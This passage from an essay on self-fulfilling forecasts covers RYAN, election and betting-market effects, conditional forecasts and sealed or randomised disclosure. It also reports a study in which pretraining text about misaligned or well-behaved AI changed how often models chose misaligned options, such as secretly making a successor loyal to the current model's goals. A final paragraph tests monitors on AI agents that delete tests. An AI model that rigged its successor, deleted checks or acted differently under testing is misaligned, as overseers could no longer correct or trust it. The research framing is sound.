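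RYAN strongly suggests that a forecasting programme can demand the evidence it expects to find. It doesn't show that a forecast made itself true, because the United States never attacked. The alarm may even have reduced the danger. When President Reagan was told in June 1984 about signs of Soviet fear, he called them "really scary". He had already written that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them. Schaefer and colleagues think it plausible that the fears RYAN encouraged also contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's turn towards disarmament.

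### Elections and betting markets

Elections provide better evidence about the effect of stated confidence, because researchers can vary the forecast that people see. In experiments published in 2020, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found that giving people a candidate's chance of winning made them more certain of the result and less likely to vote. A candidate who expects 52% of the vote might have an 85% chance of winning, which sounds much more decisive. If the leader's supporters are the ones who stay home, the forecast makes the leader less likely to win. These experiments show that the effect can occur, but not that it has decided a real election.

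Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction markets can have similar effects, mainly through donors, journalists and party leaders rather than ordinary voters. On Polymarket, the implied chance that Joe Biden would leave the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before a television debate in June to about 50% the next day. Donors who saw that number might have stopped donating, which would have made his withdrawal more likely. But the donors had also seen the debate, so the price may have had no effect of its own.

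Nechepurenko proposes an index of how much influence a price change will have. The index is higher if the change lasts, if traders agree on its direction and if many traders are involved. Donald Trump's price rose by 11 points after the debate, but only 2 of those points remained four hours later. It rose by 11 points again after the July attempt to assassinate him, and that rise lasted. The index therefore predicts that the second rise had more influence on donors and the press. This prediction is untested because Nechepurenko has no data on how they reacted. Nechepurenko also judged some of the index's inputs by eye. The paper leaves open how large any such effect is, and cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

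It is also hard to tell why a forecast turned out wrong. On the day of the Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance of winning. Those odds may have made Remain's supporters complacent, the markets may have misjudged the odds, or the odds may have been right and the less likely outcome happened. A single referendum result can't show which explanation is correct.

### Descriptions of AI in training data

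A language model learns from text that includes predictions about how AI systems will behave. If those predictions are that AI systems will deceive people, the model might learn to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most mentions of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

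The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to the current model's goals. They wrote the added documents to match one set of scenarios, based on articles, and used a second set, based on textbooks, to test whether the effects would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

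| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

There is strong evidence that descriptions of good behaviour make themselves true, at least for models like these. The effect was large, extended to the scenarios without matching documents, and persisted after further training as an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

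The evidence that gloomy descriptions make themselves true is weaker. The added documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. After training as an assistant, the model given those documents chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did find lasting increases when they added such documents late in training. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable descriptions along with hostile ones, so the result doesn't show that pessimism was the cause.

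Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting on a plan. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model. They varied what the documents described but not how confidently anyone predicted it, so it remains unknown whether a model would behave differently after reading that AI systems have a 90% chance of deceiving people rather than a 10% chance.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

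The main remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified epidemic in which many infections occur if and only if there is no social distancing. The government imposes distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads the government to prevent the infections and a low one does not. But a forecaster can correctly say that the chance is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The government then chooses distancing, and there are few infections, as forecast.

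Conditional forecasts are especially useful with the rival for whom both 10% and 90% are calibrated. Suppose the rival ignores the forecast itself but attacks when it sees the government mobilise in response. The forecaster can then give a 90% chance of attack if the government mobilises and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The government can see from this that mobilising is the main danger, which it couldn't learn from a single forecast of 10% or 90%.

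Conditional forecasting works only if the conditions capture the forecast's influence. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast gives no further information about the outcome once we know the action. For example, a forecast conditional on official distancing can still change the outcome if it frightens people into staying at home before the government decides anything. Likewise, if the rival reads the published forecast, the forecaster has to condition on the rival having read it as well as on mobilisation.

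The other limitation is that auditors can score only the branch that happens, as with the forecasting tournament's conditional questions. They never test the claim that infections are certain without distancing. This also lets the forecaster cheat. Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 95% without distancing and 50% with it, and the government picks whichever action has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the government will choose distancing, and the forecaster's expected Brier score will be 0.25 (lower is better). A dishonest forecaster can keep the 95% but claim that the chance with distancing is 99%. The government will then do nothing, so nobody will test the 99% forecast, and the expected score will be 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

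Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally can't prevent this, and offer two ways around it. One is to make the forecaster share the decision-maker's interests. If the government's adviser receives a penalty of 1 for an outbreak plus a tenth of the Brier score, the expected penalty is about 0.53 for honesty and 0.95 for the lie, so the adviser no longer has a reason to mislead the government into the worse choice. However, an honest adviser could still replace the 95% with any number above 50% without changing the government's decision or the penalty, so the forecast for the untaken branch remains unaudited.

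The second is to score an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. If two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − q(p))². When q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, this average is zero for a forecast of 50% and 0.04 for 0% or 100%, so the calibrated forecast now gets the best score instead of the worst. But the average is also zero for both calibrated forecasts about the rival, so the government can't use it to choose which one to publish. The method also requires pairs of comparable cases, which are hard to find for wars.

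### Withholding the forecast

A simpler approach is to seal the forecasts until the outcomes are known, as in a silent trial of police forecasts. Ordinary calibration tests then work, but they only measure calibration when nobody knows the forecast. If the chance of an attack is 35% without a published forecast, a sealed forecast of 35% is calibrated. But if a forecast p published by the government changed the chance to q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, publishing 35% would raise it to 41%.

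Sealing is unnecessary for some forecasts of intention. If a system says on 2 April that a state had decided to attack by 1 April, publishing the forecast can't change whether that was true. It can still spoil the outcome label, because the leaders may cancel the attack when they learn that their neighbour knows. Publishing a forecast that the state *will* decide to attack can change the decision itself.

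Boeken and colleagues also mention Covid forecasters who predicted only so far ahead that new public health measures would not have time to make much difference. Forecasting only a day or two ahead would reduce the problem for slow decisions such as mobilisation, but not for a driver and a pedestrian who react to each other within a second.

Randomised disclosure measures the effect of a forecast directly. Suppose a phone company's system gives each of 400 customers a 70% chance of intending to leave, and staff stop offering discounts to customers they consider lost. The company shows staff the forecasts for a random half of these customers. If 62% of that half leave, compared with 35% of the others, showing the forecast raised the rate by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 70% forecast was too high in both groups, and much of the apparent intention to leave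 resulted from how staff treated customers.

This comparison doesn't show how staff would react to a different forecast. To find out, the company would have to show them altered forecasts, which would deceive them unless they had agreed to it. Small alterations would do little harm, but detecting their effects takes a lot of data. If forecasts of 65% and 75% led to departure rates of 59% and 65%, the company would need about 1,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small alterations around 70% would also not reveal whether staff react very differently once a forecast crosses 50%.

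These experiments are far easier when the predicted agent is an AI system. An auditor can add a statement such as "the monitor gives a 30% chance that you will delete this test" to the agent's saved state and rerun it 200 times. Repeating this with ten different percentages takes 2,000 runs. The results give an estimate of q at each percentage and show any abrupt change between neighbouring ones. The agent may react differently if it recognises that it is being tested. But if the estimates reveal two calibrated forecasts, one with many deletions and one with few, the developer will at least know to choose between them before showing the agent either number.
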